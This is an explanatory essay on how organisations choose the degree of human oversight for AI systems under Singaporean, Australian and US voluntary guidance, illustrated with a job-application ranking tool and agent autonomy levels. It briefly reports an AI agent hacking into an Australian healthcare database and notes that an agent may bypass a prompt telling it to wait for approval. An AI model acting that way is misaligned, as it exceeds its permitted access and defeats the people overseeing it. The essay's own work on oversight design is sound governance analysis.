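# Choosing how much human involvement an AI system needs under voluntary guidance

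## The decision and the guidance that informs it

An organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system must choose how much of each decision to leave to a person and when that person can act. In many places no law sets this degree of human involvement. Governments and standards bodies publish voluntary guidance on how to choose it, but ignoring the guidance carries no penalty in itself.

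Suppose a firm buys a tool that ranks job applications by how well they match the job description, and everyone below a certain line is rejected. The firm must decide whether a recruiter reads every application, only those the tool would reject, or none. If 1,000 people apply and the tool puts 50 forward, a recruiter who reads all 1,000 saves little time, because the ranking only shows where to start. Reading only the rejected applications still means reading 950, but it focuses the recruiter on the mistake that nobody would otherwise notice. A weak candidate who gets through will meet a person at interview, while a strong one who is turned away will not. If the recruiter reads none, the firm keeps all the time the tool saves, but nobody checks for faults in the ranking before they affect applicants. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), an Australian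 government publication, gives the example of a biased shortlisting tool that could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices.

### Who takes part

The developer builds the tool, and the deployer, here the hiring firm, uses it in its work. The reviewer is the recruiter at the firm who checks what the tool produces. The affected person is the applicant the decision is about.

The guidance documents divide these parties slightly differently. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, has "AI solution providers", "organisations" and "individuals", and treats an organisation that develops its own system as its own provider. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, splits the developer's side further, into model developers,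 platform providers, tooling providers and the system providers who assemble the finished product. The split matters to a buyer because the vendor of the ranking tool may have built it on another company's language model, and the hiring firm may have no contract with that company. IMDA advises organisations to set out each party's obligations in the contract, and to reconsider the purchase if the gaps leave more risk than they can tolerate.

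The job applicant fits awkwardly into both Singaporean schemes. PDPC defines "individuals" as people to whom an organisation supplies, or intends to supply, AI products or services, and an applicant buys nothing, although PDPC's method for assessing harm does cover anyone about whom the organisation decides. IMDA's simplified chain ends with the end user, here the recruiter. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's guidance accommodates the applicant better. It recommends that an organisation identify the groups its system may affect, paying particular attention to vulnerable people, and give them a way to challenge decisions. That seems the better starting point for hiring, because the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrongful rejection and has no say in how many files the recruiter reads.

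### A question of degree, asked for each decision

The recruiter could also read only some of the rejected files, such as the 100 closest to the cutoff, a random sample, or those the tool scored with low confidence. PDPC distinguishes three broad levels of human involvement, in which a person must approve each outcome (human-in-the-loop), monitors the system and can take over (human-over-the-loop), or cannot override it (human-out-of-the-loop).

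The degree of human involvement can also vary within a single system. A recruitment product extracts qualifications from CVs, ranks people, rejects some and invites others, and misreading a graduation date is very different from choosing the wrong person to hire. X0PA, a recruitment-software company whose practice IMDA describes, requires human approval at shortlisting and at final selection and lets its software run between them. Dayos, a business-automation company, considered each type of request to its internal IT desk separately. Its software resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Suade Labs, one of PDPC's examples, sells software that analyses financial regulation.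 It keeps a human expert in charge of interpreting the results, while people only supervise and adjust the tuning of the underlying model.

How much human involvement an AI system needs depends on how it is used as well as what it does. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre contrasts a firm that uses ChatGPT to draft marketing e-mails with one that uses it to assess job applications. The risks differ although the product is the same. A chatbot that answers simple questions in office hours, when staff can monitor it, also becomes riskier once it runs day and night without oversight and takes harder questions. A developer therefore can't set one level of human involvement for all its customers. It can offer settings and describe the tool's limits, but only the deployer knows what a rejection by the tool will lead to.

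### A design decision and a governance decision

The choice depends partly on what the tool can technically do. If the ranking tool can send rejection e-mails by itself, a recruiter who reads the rejected files on Friday may be correcting decisions that reached applicants on Tuesday. The firm needs a permission setting that holds the e-mails until the recruiter approves them, and someone has to check before the purchase whether the tool has one. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval. It also prefers a hard block, such as removing the software's access to the "send" function, to a written prompt that tells it to wait, because a system may bypass or "forget" a prompt.

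A recruiter's approval means little if the interface shows only the number 62 beside a name, because the recruiter has little basis for agreeing or disagreeing. X0PA shows its users the reasons for a ranking along with the score, and PDPC holds that a person who makes the final decision needs to know which factors the system used and how much weight each carried. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends clear points at which a person can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system, and a way to keep critical functions going without it. For the hiring firm, that means having someone who can halt the tool in the middle of a recruitment round and reinstate the applicants it rejected, and enough staff who still know how to sort applications by hand.

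Engineers cannot determine how many wrongful rejections the firm should accept. PDPC treats choosing the degree of human involvement as part of setting a risk appetite, which is the risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. In PDPC's method, the firm first states its commercial objective, which might be faster hiring or more consistent treatment of candidates. It then weighs that objective against the risks, guided by its corporate values. If it departs from those values, it does so consciously and records why. It reviews the assessment periodically. PDPC notes that the documentation helps the organisation respond when an individual or a regulator later challenges what it did.

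Someone has to sign off on how much human involvement a system needs, and a recruiter is badly placed to do so because reading 950 files takes hours that somebody else must agree to pay for. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends one senior leader with authority over all of an organisation's AI use and a named accountable person for each system. IMDA gives boards, executives and department heads the job of defining which uses the organisation permits. Senior review can be limited to riskier projects. At the payments company Mastercard, as PDPC describes it, a governance council of senior officers and specialists reviews projects that score as high-risk, and low-risk projects go ahead without it. The decision can also be part of an organisation's existing risk management. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, tells its examiners that banks need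 not define a separate risk appetite for AI, and OCC (2026) treats AI as adding to or altering the risks a bank already manages.

A system's design may not support the oversight that its governance requires. For example, a board may decide that a person must approve every rejection, but the tool it has bought may have no way to hold a rejection for approval. Where a vendor's product lacks the controls a deployer needs, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building a system in-house or narrowing the use. These options are easier to consider before the deployer signs a contract.

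### Risk and AI agents

IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood (the probability that something goes wrong) and impact (how severe the result would be). PDPC uses the same two quantities, which it calls probability and severity of harm, as the axes of a simple matrix. It gives no formula for either, and expects, for example, a hospital that risks a wrong diagnosis to measure harm differently from a clothes shop that risks a poor recommendation.

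To apply the definition, the deployer also has to consider how many people the tool will affect. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in 100. It would reject two people for a vacancy with 200 qualified applicants, and 100 people across 50 such vacancies in a year, although the likelihood for any one applicant stays the same. A firm that assesses only a single applicant's file will miss this total. PDPC also notes that some risks appear only at the level of a group. If many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, for example, they may move together and make the whole market more volatile.

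The timing of the risk estimate also matters. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. A recruiter's reading of the files is itself a safeguard. If the firm counts it when estimating the risk, and then concludes from the low estimate that the recruiter needn't read the files, its reasoning is circular. The sensible order is to assess the inherent risk, choose the human role and the other safeguards, and then ask whether the residual risk is tolerable. IMDA warns that some residual risk will always remain.

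Unlike the ranking tool, which only produces a list, an AI agent usually has some ability to plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user, though IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. IMDA's framework deals with agents built on generative AI models. Such an agent typically consists of a language model, written instructions, tools for acting on other systems and sometimes a memory. A recruiting agent might search a database for candidates, write to the promising ones, conduct a first interview and book a second.

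An agent's action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The two can vary separately. One of IMDA's examples is a software-engineering agent that is free to search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything. Another can browse the web and modify files, but follows a fixed procedure or needs a person's approval at each step. The OCC makes the same distinction when it warns examiners against judging risk by technical sophistication, because a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

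Agents make the recruiter's problem harder because each message or booking is another action that a person might check. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends instead that organisations choose checkpoints where the agent must stop for human approval.

### Where the guidance comes from and how current it is

Singapore launched the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020. PDPC calls it "living and voluntary" and invites organisations to adopt the parts that suit them. The second edition, which is still current, gave the chapter on human involvement its present title and added the reversibility of harm and the feasibility of human review to the factors an organisation may weigh. PDPC did not write the framework for organisations whose off-the-shelf software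 gains AI features in an update, such as a firm whose existing recruitment package acquires a ranking button.

The framework for agents builds on the 2020 document. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced it at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), lists its four parts: limiting risks at the outset, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling responsible use by end users. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. This version added risk factors for complex systems and third-party products, and more advice on detecting reviewers who approve without thinking.

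Version 1.5 remains the latest, but more changes are likely. In October 2026, members of Singapore's Parliament asked about AI agents after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. Senior minister of state Tan Kiat How replied that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) described the kit as a response to reports of agents acting in unintended ways. On 4 November, the government was still working on safeguards and standards with industry and regulators, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

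Australia's guidance dates from 21 October 2025 and replaced the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The National AI Centre's official page, *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), offers a short version for beginners and a detailed one for organisations that use more AI, along with a screening tool and templates. The centre condensed the old standard's ten "guardrails" into six practices, the last of which is to maintain human control, and widened the audience from deployers to include developers. It also asks organisations to keep a register of AI that includes features embedded in human-resources software, so the register would cover the ranking button that falls outside the Singaporean document. The October 2025 text still stands. In July 2026 the Australian government announced mandatory rules and a new Office of AI to coordinate policy, but a law firm's briefing, Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian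 Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), shows that the rules concern matters such as data centres' use of power and water.

The main document in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary, applies to any sector and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The govern function applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is now revising the framework and has not yet issued the new version.

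Readers looking for the American documents will also find new terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The OCC's framework for bank examiners accordingly uses "SI agents" throughout to mean AI agents. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last modified the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

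## Degrees of human involvement

The usual terms for human involvement are human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. PDPC distinguishes the three by whether a decision can take effect without a person and, if it can, whether anyone can still step in.

### In, over and out of the loop

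When a human is in the loop, that person keeps full control and the AI only supplies recommendations or other input. No decision takes effect until the person takes an affirmative step, such as giving a command to proceed. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition but makes the final decision on both. The system must give the doctor enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors and correlations behind its recommendation.

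When a human is over the loop (PDPC also uses "on the loop"), the system acts by itself while a person monitors it. That person can adjust the system's parameters while it runs and take control if something unexpected or undesirable happens, such as a model failure. PDPC's example is satellite navigation. The system plans several routes and the driver picks one. When traffic builds up, the driver can change the settings without reprogramming the route. PDPC doesn't state what this arrangement requires of the system, but its definition implies that the person monitoring it needs a current view of what the system is doing, some sign that it is going wrong, a control that works and enough time to use it.

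The navigation example is a little awkward. The system doesn't steer the car, so a route takes effect only if the driver follows it, and by that test the driver is in the loop. The example works better if it is about planning the route, which the system does by itself while the driver watches.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody oversees the execution of decisions or can override them. PDPC gives the example of a shop's software that suggests products to customers based on their profiles, and may create new kinds of profile. The software decides which products to show, so a shopper's freedom not to buy doesn't put a person in the loop. That freedom does make a poor suggestion fairly harmless, which is why PDPC rates the severity as low. PDPC also describes an airline whose model forecasts demand and likely disruptions, and whose scheduling program acts on the forecasts. Neither system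 needs an approval screen, though the deployer will want records to find out later what went wrong.

For safety-critical systems, PDPC also recommends that a person be able to take control, with enough information to make meaningful decisions, or to shut the system down safely where human control is not possible.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses the same terms differently. It describes a "human-in-command" who holds ultimate authority, a human in the loop who gives real-time feedback on medium- and high-risk systems, and a human on the loop who supervises low-risk ones. One example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which PDPC would call in the loop. Tying each term to a level of risk also makes the terms less useful for choosing how much involvement a system needs, because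 a deployer may find that a high-risk system has only someone watching it, and needs a name for that arrangement in order to object to it.

### Finer scales

Engineers had drawn much finer distinctions decades earlier. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. Sheridan published a simplified version in 1992, which Inagaki gives in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). The levels are roughly as follows, with the nearest PDPC terms alongside.

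| Level | What the computer does | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task | None, since there is no automation |
| 2 | Offers all the options | In |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Over, until the time runs out |
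| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Over if the person can still take control, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | As for level 7 |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Usually out |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Out |

PDPC counts levels 2 to 5 as in the loop, but the person's job differs a lot between them. In the hiring example, the recruiter at level 2 can choose from all 1,000 applications. At level 3, the recruiter chooses from the 50 that the tool has selected, so the tool has in effect decided about the other 950. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue more generally in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that fetching options seems a lesser role than selecting one, but that if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it isn't clear who holds the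 power. For this and other reasons, they doubt that the levels form a true order from low to high.

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the system acts. A recruiter who gets a full list of the day's rejections each evening is at level 7, but may be unable to withdraw any of them. PDPC's terms depend on what a person can do, so they distinguish a recruiter who can stop the next batch from one who can only read about rejections already sent. A deployer needs to know both what the person is told and what they can do, and neither scheme covers both well.

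Johnson and colleagues also describe what the scale lost as researchers condensed it. The original table ran to three pages and had separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and teams. In the original level 6, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed version allows only "a restricted time to veto". Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

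The limit to one step matters because a machine's autonomy depends on how large a task one has in mind. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The cars could be fully autonomous on the course but unable to go to the shop for groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Similarly, a firm may describe its hiring software as "human-in-the-loop" because a recruiter makes the final offer, even though the label is true of only one of several steps.

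Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem in 2000. As Inagaki explains, they separated four functions that can each have their own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The ranking tool might gather and analyse information automatically, by extracting qualifications from CVs and scoring them, then suggest a rejection and leave the recruiter to send the e-mail. The recruiter is then in the loop for the decision and the action, but nobody checks whether the tool extracted the qualifications correctly.

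Automating the early functions can shape a decision that formally belongs to a person. Inagaki describes an aircraft whose engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the system delays the warning bell until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet, or until perhaps 25 seconds after it passes its decision speed. There are good reasons not to distract a pilot at that moment, but the delay means that a pilot with full control of the aircraft does not control when they learn of the fire.

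A bank can also have people review the earlier stages. IMDA describes a system at Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of OCBC, that reads material such as tax submissions and property documents and drafts a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. Designated reviewers approve the final memo, but people also review the work after the system has assessed the financial documents. They can then catch an error, such as a misread dividend statement, before it gets into the memo.

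Johnson and colleagues think the four functions still leave too much out, because they show that tasks differ but not how the people and machines doing them depend on each other. They propose listing what each party needs from the other. For example, a person who approves an action depends on the computer for the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and a confidence level, while the computer depends on the person for approval and any constraints. A deployer may find such a list more useful than a number from one to ten.

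The degree of human involvement can also change over time. Inagaki argues that designers should decide "who does what and when", using an airliner's horizontal and vertical navigation as an example. Pilots usually handle both at take-off, may hand vertical navigation to automation during the climb, often leave both to automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Human involvement in a customer-service chatbot also changes during the day if staff can take over conversations only until 6 p.m.

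### Autonomy and action-space in AI agents

An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, so a person can guide it along the way as well as approve or watch what it does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. It illustrates them with one request for a research report, using an agent with the same model and tools at every level.

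As an *operator*, the user plans and does most of the work, while the agent suggests searches or summarises a document on request. As a *collaborator*, the user splits the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over directly. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches a consequential action. As an *observer*, the user can read the logs but can intervene only by using an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

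IMDA draws on the essay for its own four modes:

- **Agent proposes, human operates:** a person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate:** the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves:** the agent stops for a person only when something fails or a step is critical, for example when it is about to delete a database or pay out more than a fixed sum.
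- **Agent operates, human observes:** the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA's modes omit the essay's consultant role, and IMDA uses "operates" more narrowly than the essay, where the operator also does the planning. Only the first mode corresponds neatly to a loop term, since a person who approves every action is in the loop throughout. In the second, the person is in the loop for the database and over the loop for everything else. In the third, the agent may run unwatched between the critical steps. An observer who only reads logs afterwards is out of the loop. The essay's observer has an emergency switch, which gives some power to intervene, but stopping an agent gives less control than taking over its work. It seems fair to call this a weak form of over-the-loop oversight when someone is on duty to use the switch, and out of the loop when nobody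 is.

The essay's main claim is that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent can still consult its user before each action. The proposed test of an agent's autonomy level fits this claim less well, because it measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent passes a set threshold. A deployer would also have to check how much involvement the product enforces, because an agent that can finish a job alone may or may not stop to ask.

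A deployer can also restrict an agent's action-space. IMDA's software-engineering agent shows how action-space and autonomy combine:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Can list files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write files or use the web | Can browse the web and read and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
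| **More autonomy** | Can search and read any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach external systems | Can browse the web, write code, run tests and deploy features and fixes independently |

The deployer moves an agent from left to right by giving it more tools or wider permissions. Access can extend from a sealed test environment to the firm's internal systems and then to outside services, and from reading to writing. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do, because a "computer use" agent may have only one main tool, a computer with a browser, but can click and type anything a person could.

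To move an agent from top to bottom, the deployer loosens its instructions or removes approvals. More human involvement doesn't by itself make one agent safer than another. The agent at the bottom left works without approval, but it can't change a file or send one outside the firm. The agent at the top right can do both, so a careless approver could let through nearly everything the agent at the bottom right might do.

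IMDA says that an agent's autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on the level of human involvement, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy only as how far an agent is meant to operate without its user. An agent that follows a strict procedure all night with nobody watching gets little autonomy from its instructions but a great deal from the lack of supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs constantly in the background. A deployer should therefore record how much freedom the agent has in choosing its steps separately from how often a person checks them.

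### Where the labels give out

Suppose the hiring firm's tool queues its rejection e-mails and sends them after an hour unless a recruiter stops them. The recruiter isn't in the loop, because the e-mails go out if nobody does anything. The recruiter is over the loop during that hour and out of the loop afterwards. An hour is "plenty of time" to review one rejection, but 950 rejections leave less than four seconds each, and if the tool queues them at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the recruiter probably won't see them in time. If the firm reversed the default, so that e-mails went out only after a recruiter approved them, the recruiter would be in the loop even if nothing else changed.

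Suppose the recruiter must approve a random tenth of the 950 rejections before they go out. The recruiter is then in the loop for 95 applicants and out of it for 855. If 19 of the 950 rejections are wrong, the sample will contain about two of them on average, with roughly an 87% chance of at least one. Sampling is therefore a decent way to learn that the tool has a fault, provided the recruiter recognises a wrong rejection on sight. It helps the other 17 or so wrongly rejected applicants only if the firm then reviews the remaining files.

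The software company Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of its agent's completed routine IT fixes every two weeks. Every such fix is reversible, so the company can undo mistakes. According to IMDA, no human engineer is in the loop, but the employee who asked for help confirms or pushes back on each fix the agent proposes. The employee can tell whether a new password works but, without an engineer's knowledge, is less likely to notice that the agent has granted too much access.

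Some systems run without anyone reviewing individual decisions, while a team re-examines the model every month. PDPC's example suggests that these systems count as out of the loop. The online shop in that example regularly reviews its use of automated recommendations but is still out of the loop, because no person can override a particular recommendation. The monthly examination involves people in a different decision, whether to keep using the model. A firm that filled four vacancies a month with the ranking tool could reject 3,800 people between examinations, and a fault that the team found on the last day would already have affected all of them.

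A recommendation that people nearly always follow is harder to classify. Inagaki describes an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, for example, when it predicts a mid-air collision. The pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. He still puts the system at level 4, a mere suggestion, because pilots can disregard an advisory they are sure is wrong and the system he describes cannot move the aircraft itself. Similarly, a recruiter who accepts 99% of a tool's rejections is in the loop under PDPC's definition, because nothing happens until the recruiter acts.

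The label correctly describes the recruiter's formal power, but it doesn't show whether the recruiter is doing anything useful. The recruiter may be approving the tool's output because it is right 99% of the time, or may have stopped reading, and the acceptance rate alone can't show which. The label also doesn't settle whether a court would regard the decision as solely automated.

### Several degrees in one system

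According to PDPC, the regulatory-software firm Suade Labs put people in the loop for its results because interpreting them takes legal or policy knowledge, and a wrong recommendation could leave a customer in costly breach of a regulation. It put people over the loop for tuning the model. By default, Suade tunes the model to favour false positives (flagging something that turns out not to matter) over false negatives (missing something that does). But its research found that some users preferred the opposite, so people can adjust the model to suit them.

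The two arrangements affect each other. A user who accepts more false negatives gets fewer irrelevant flags, but the model also misses more of the relevant items, and an expert who reviews only what the model flags can't correct those omissions. The setting that people supervise therefore limits what the expert in the loop can catch. Suade's customers may be content with that trade-off, particularly if false alarms were wasting their experts' time. A deployer that asked only who approves the results would overlook it.

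### What a full specification must state

"Human-in-the-loop" on its own is too vague to build or audit. A usable specification names the decision, the person who acts on it, the moment when they can act, what they have the power to do, and what happens if they don't respond. For the hiring firm, it might look like this:

| Decision | Who acts | When | With what power | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
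| Reject an applicant | The recruiter for that vacancy | Before the e-mail leaves | Approve or reverse the rejection, with the full application in view | The e-mail stays on hold and the case goes to the head of recruitment after three days |
| Invite an applicant to interview | The recruiter for that vacancy | From the invitation until the interview | Cancel or rebook | The invitation stands |
| Keep the current cutoff score | The head of recruitment | Monthly, and after any software update | Change the score, suspend the tool or reopen past rejections | The tool stops ranking applications for new vacancies |

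In PDPC's terms, the recruiter is in the loop for rejections and over the loop for invitations. The head of recruitment is in the loop for the cutoff but out of the loop for the individual scores the tool produces. The table, unlike the three labels alone, is detailed enough for an engineer to build the hold on rejection e-mails and for an auditor to test whether it works.

The specification must also identify the version of the system and its tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates capping the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's technical specifications or its environment could invalidate the certificate. Such changes matter even without a certificate. If the vendor lets the ranking tool message applicants directly, a recruiter who approves only the rejection e-mails no longer controls everything that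 applicants receive.

The last column is the easiest to leave blank, because people tend to plan for a reviewer who is available. Holding the decision is a sensible default for a rejection, since an applicant who waits three more days loses little. Waiting can be dangerous when delay does harm, as with a moving machine or a hospital alarm. In those cases, the designer has to choose a safe state for the system to enter by itself, and test that it does so when nobody answers.

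## What a person is there to do

A deployer could complete such a specification without deciding why it wants a person there. The hiring firm might want its recruiter to catch wrongful rejections, or it might only want someone to name when an applicant complains. A recruiter with no time to read the files could serve only the second purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines laws that call for human involvement and finds that policymakers rarely state what they want the person to achieve. Without knowing the goal, nobody can tell whether the person improves anything.

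"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles for a person. The person may correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or answer for the outcome. They may also slow the system down, help users deal with it, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or merely serve as proof that somebody did something. One person often fills several roles, and some of the roles have nothing to do with accuracy.

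The powers a person needs depend on the role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs to know how the system reached them, but needn't be able to alter them. Someone whose only job is to absorb blame needs no power at all. For the purposes that matter most to a deployer, the same reasoning gives roughly this:

| Purpose | Degree of involvement | Latest useful moment |
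|---|---|---|
| Catch an error in one case | In the loop if nobody can undo the result; otherwise over the loop, or later review | Before the harm becomes permanent |
| Take over when the system fails | Over the loop | While the system is running |
| Keep the skill to work without it | The person does some of the work unaided | Regularly, before any failure |
| Answer for an individual outcome | In the loop, with real power to refuse | Before the decision takes effect |
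| Hear the affected person | A person decides the objection, whatever the degree beforehand | Before the decision takes effect if it is irreversible; otherwise soon after |
| Give the decision legitimacy | A person who can explain it, in the loop or not | When the affected person learns of it |

### Catching errors and taking over

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The gap may partly reflect which cases reached a reviewer, and 44% is still far too high. Even so, there is a strong case for having a person check before the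 agency takes any money, because a refund can't undo the months people spend without it. Michigan later settled a class action by agreeing to involve a person in every fraud determination.

MIDAS got facts wrong. A system can also be right about most people but wrong about a particular person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a tool that assumes blood transfusions are available when it estimates the risk of a medical treatment. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion should adjust the estimate. A reviewer needs information that the tool lacks to make this kind of correction, so a recruiter who sees only a hiring tool's summary of a CV can't make it.

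Bias is harder to correct one case at a time. If the ranking tool marks down older applicants slightly, each rejection may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares rejection rates across age groups. The head of recruitment is best placed to catch it at the monthly review of the cutoff, provided the firm can reopen past rejections.

Taking over from a failed system requires skill as well as authority. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled (its wings lost lift). The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the two junior pilots had spent most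 of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and that skills decay when automation takes over.

Approving a machine's output doesn't maintain such a skill. A recruiter who stays in the loop by approving every rejection may still forget how to sort 1,000 applications unaided. To preserve the skill, the firm would have to have recruiters sort the applications for an occasional vacancy by hand, even though this takes longer and the tool might have done it better.

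### Hearing people and giving reasons

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, but the mistake was discovered only when one official took the trouble to investigate. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and presents it as the most powerful example of what people fear from machine decisions.

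A person can do this job after the system has acted, as long as someone can still reverse the result. An appeal can restore a housing benefit, but it can't give an applicant a position that the firm has since filled, so the firm would have to hear objections to rejections before it makes an offer. Whoever hears the objection must also be able to act on it. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who lacks that power and can only tell people that the computer won't allow anything else.

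A decision's legitimacy depends partly on how people see it. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered far more. Involving a person might therefore make a decision more acceptable without improving it. Crootof and colleagues warn that such a person may only appear to justify a decision by rationalising it after the fact. A deployer that wants its decisions to deserve acceptance needs someone who understands why the system produced the result.

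Some purposes are awkward to admit, such as protecting jobs. Professionals who want to keep theirs often argue that they are needed to catch errors, and sometimes they are. If accuracy is the real concern, though, a better algorithm might meet it more cheaply. A person can also be there to slow a system down. If a rule requires human approval of individual trades to restrain high-frequency trading, faster approval would defeat its purpose.

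### Whether a person should always take some decisions

Many people think that certain decisions belong to human beings however good the machine is. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those endorsing some form of this right. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions affect a person so seriously that whoever makes them owes that person respect, and must treat them as more than a set of data.
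2. Respect requires a chance to put one's case, and reasons that one can discuss and dispute.
3. Someone must also be responsible for the decision.
4. Only a person can weigh what the affected person says, stand behind reasons and bear responsibility.
5. So a person should take these decisions, even where a machine would make fewer mistakes.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. One defence of it is that, under the rule of law, anyone who dispenses justice must also be eligible to be subject to it. A machine, unlike a judge, could never be a defendant. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, sets out this defence in discussing work by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed human judges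 tend to overlook.

Huq, who writes mainly about decisions by the state, thinks the argument fails. Huq doubts that a person always shows people more respect than a machine does. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone in minutes, in public, and perhaps with dislike. Some people may prefer an impersonal process that doesn't expose their failings to a powerful stranger. This is a good objection to hurried hearings, but it doesn't show that people who want a hearing should go without one.

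Huq points out that human minds are opaque too, and that officials make many important decisions without explaining them. The US Supreme Court, for example, routinely declines to hear cases without saying why. A machine's decisions also have reasons, in a sense, because its designers chose its goal, data and method before it processed any particular case. But a design document doesn't answer someone who says the system used another person's record. And officials who often give no reasons may be failing the people affected.

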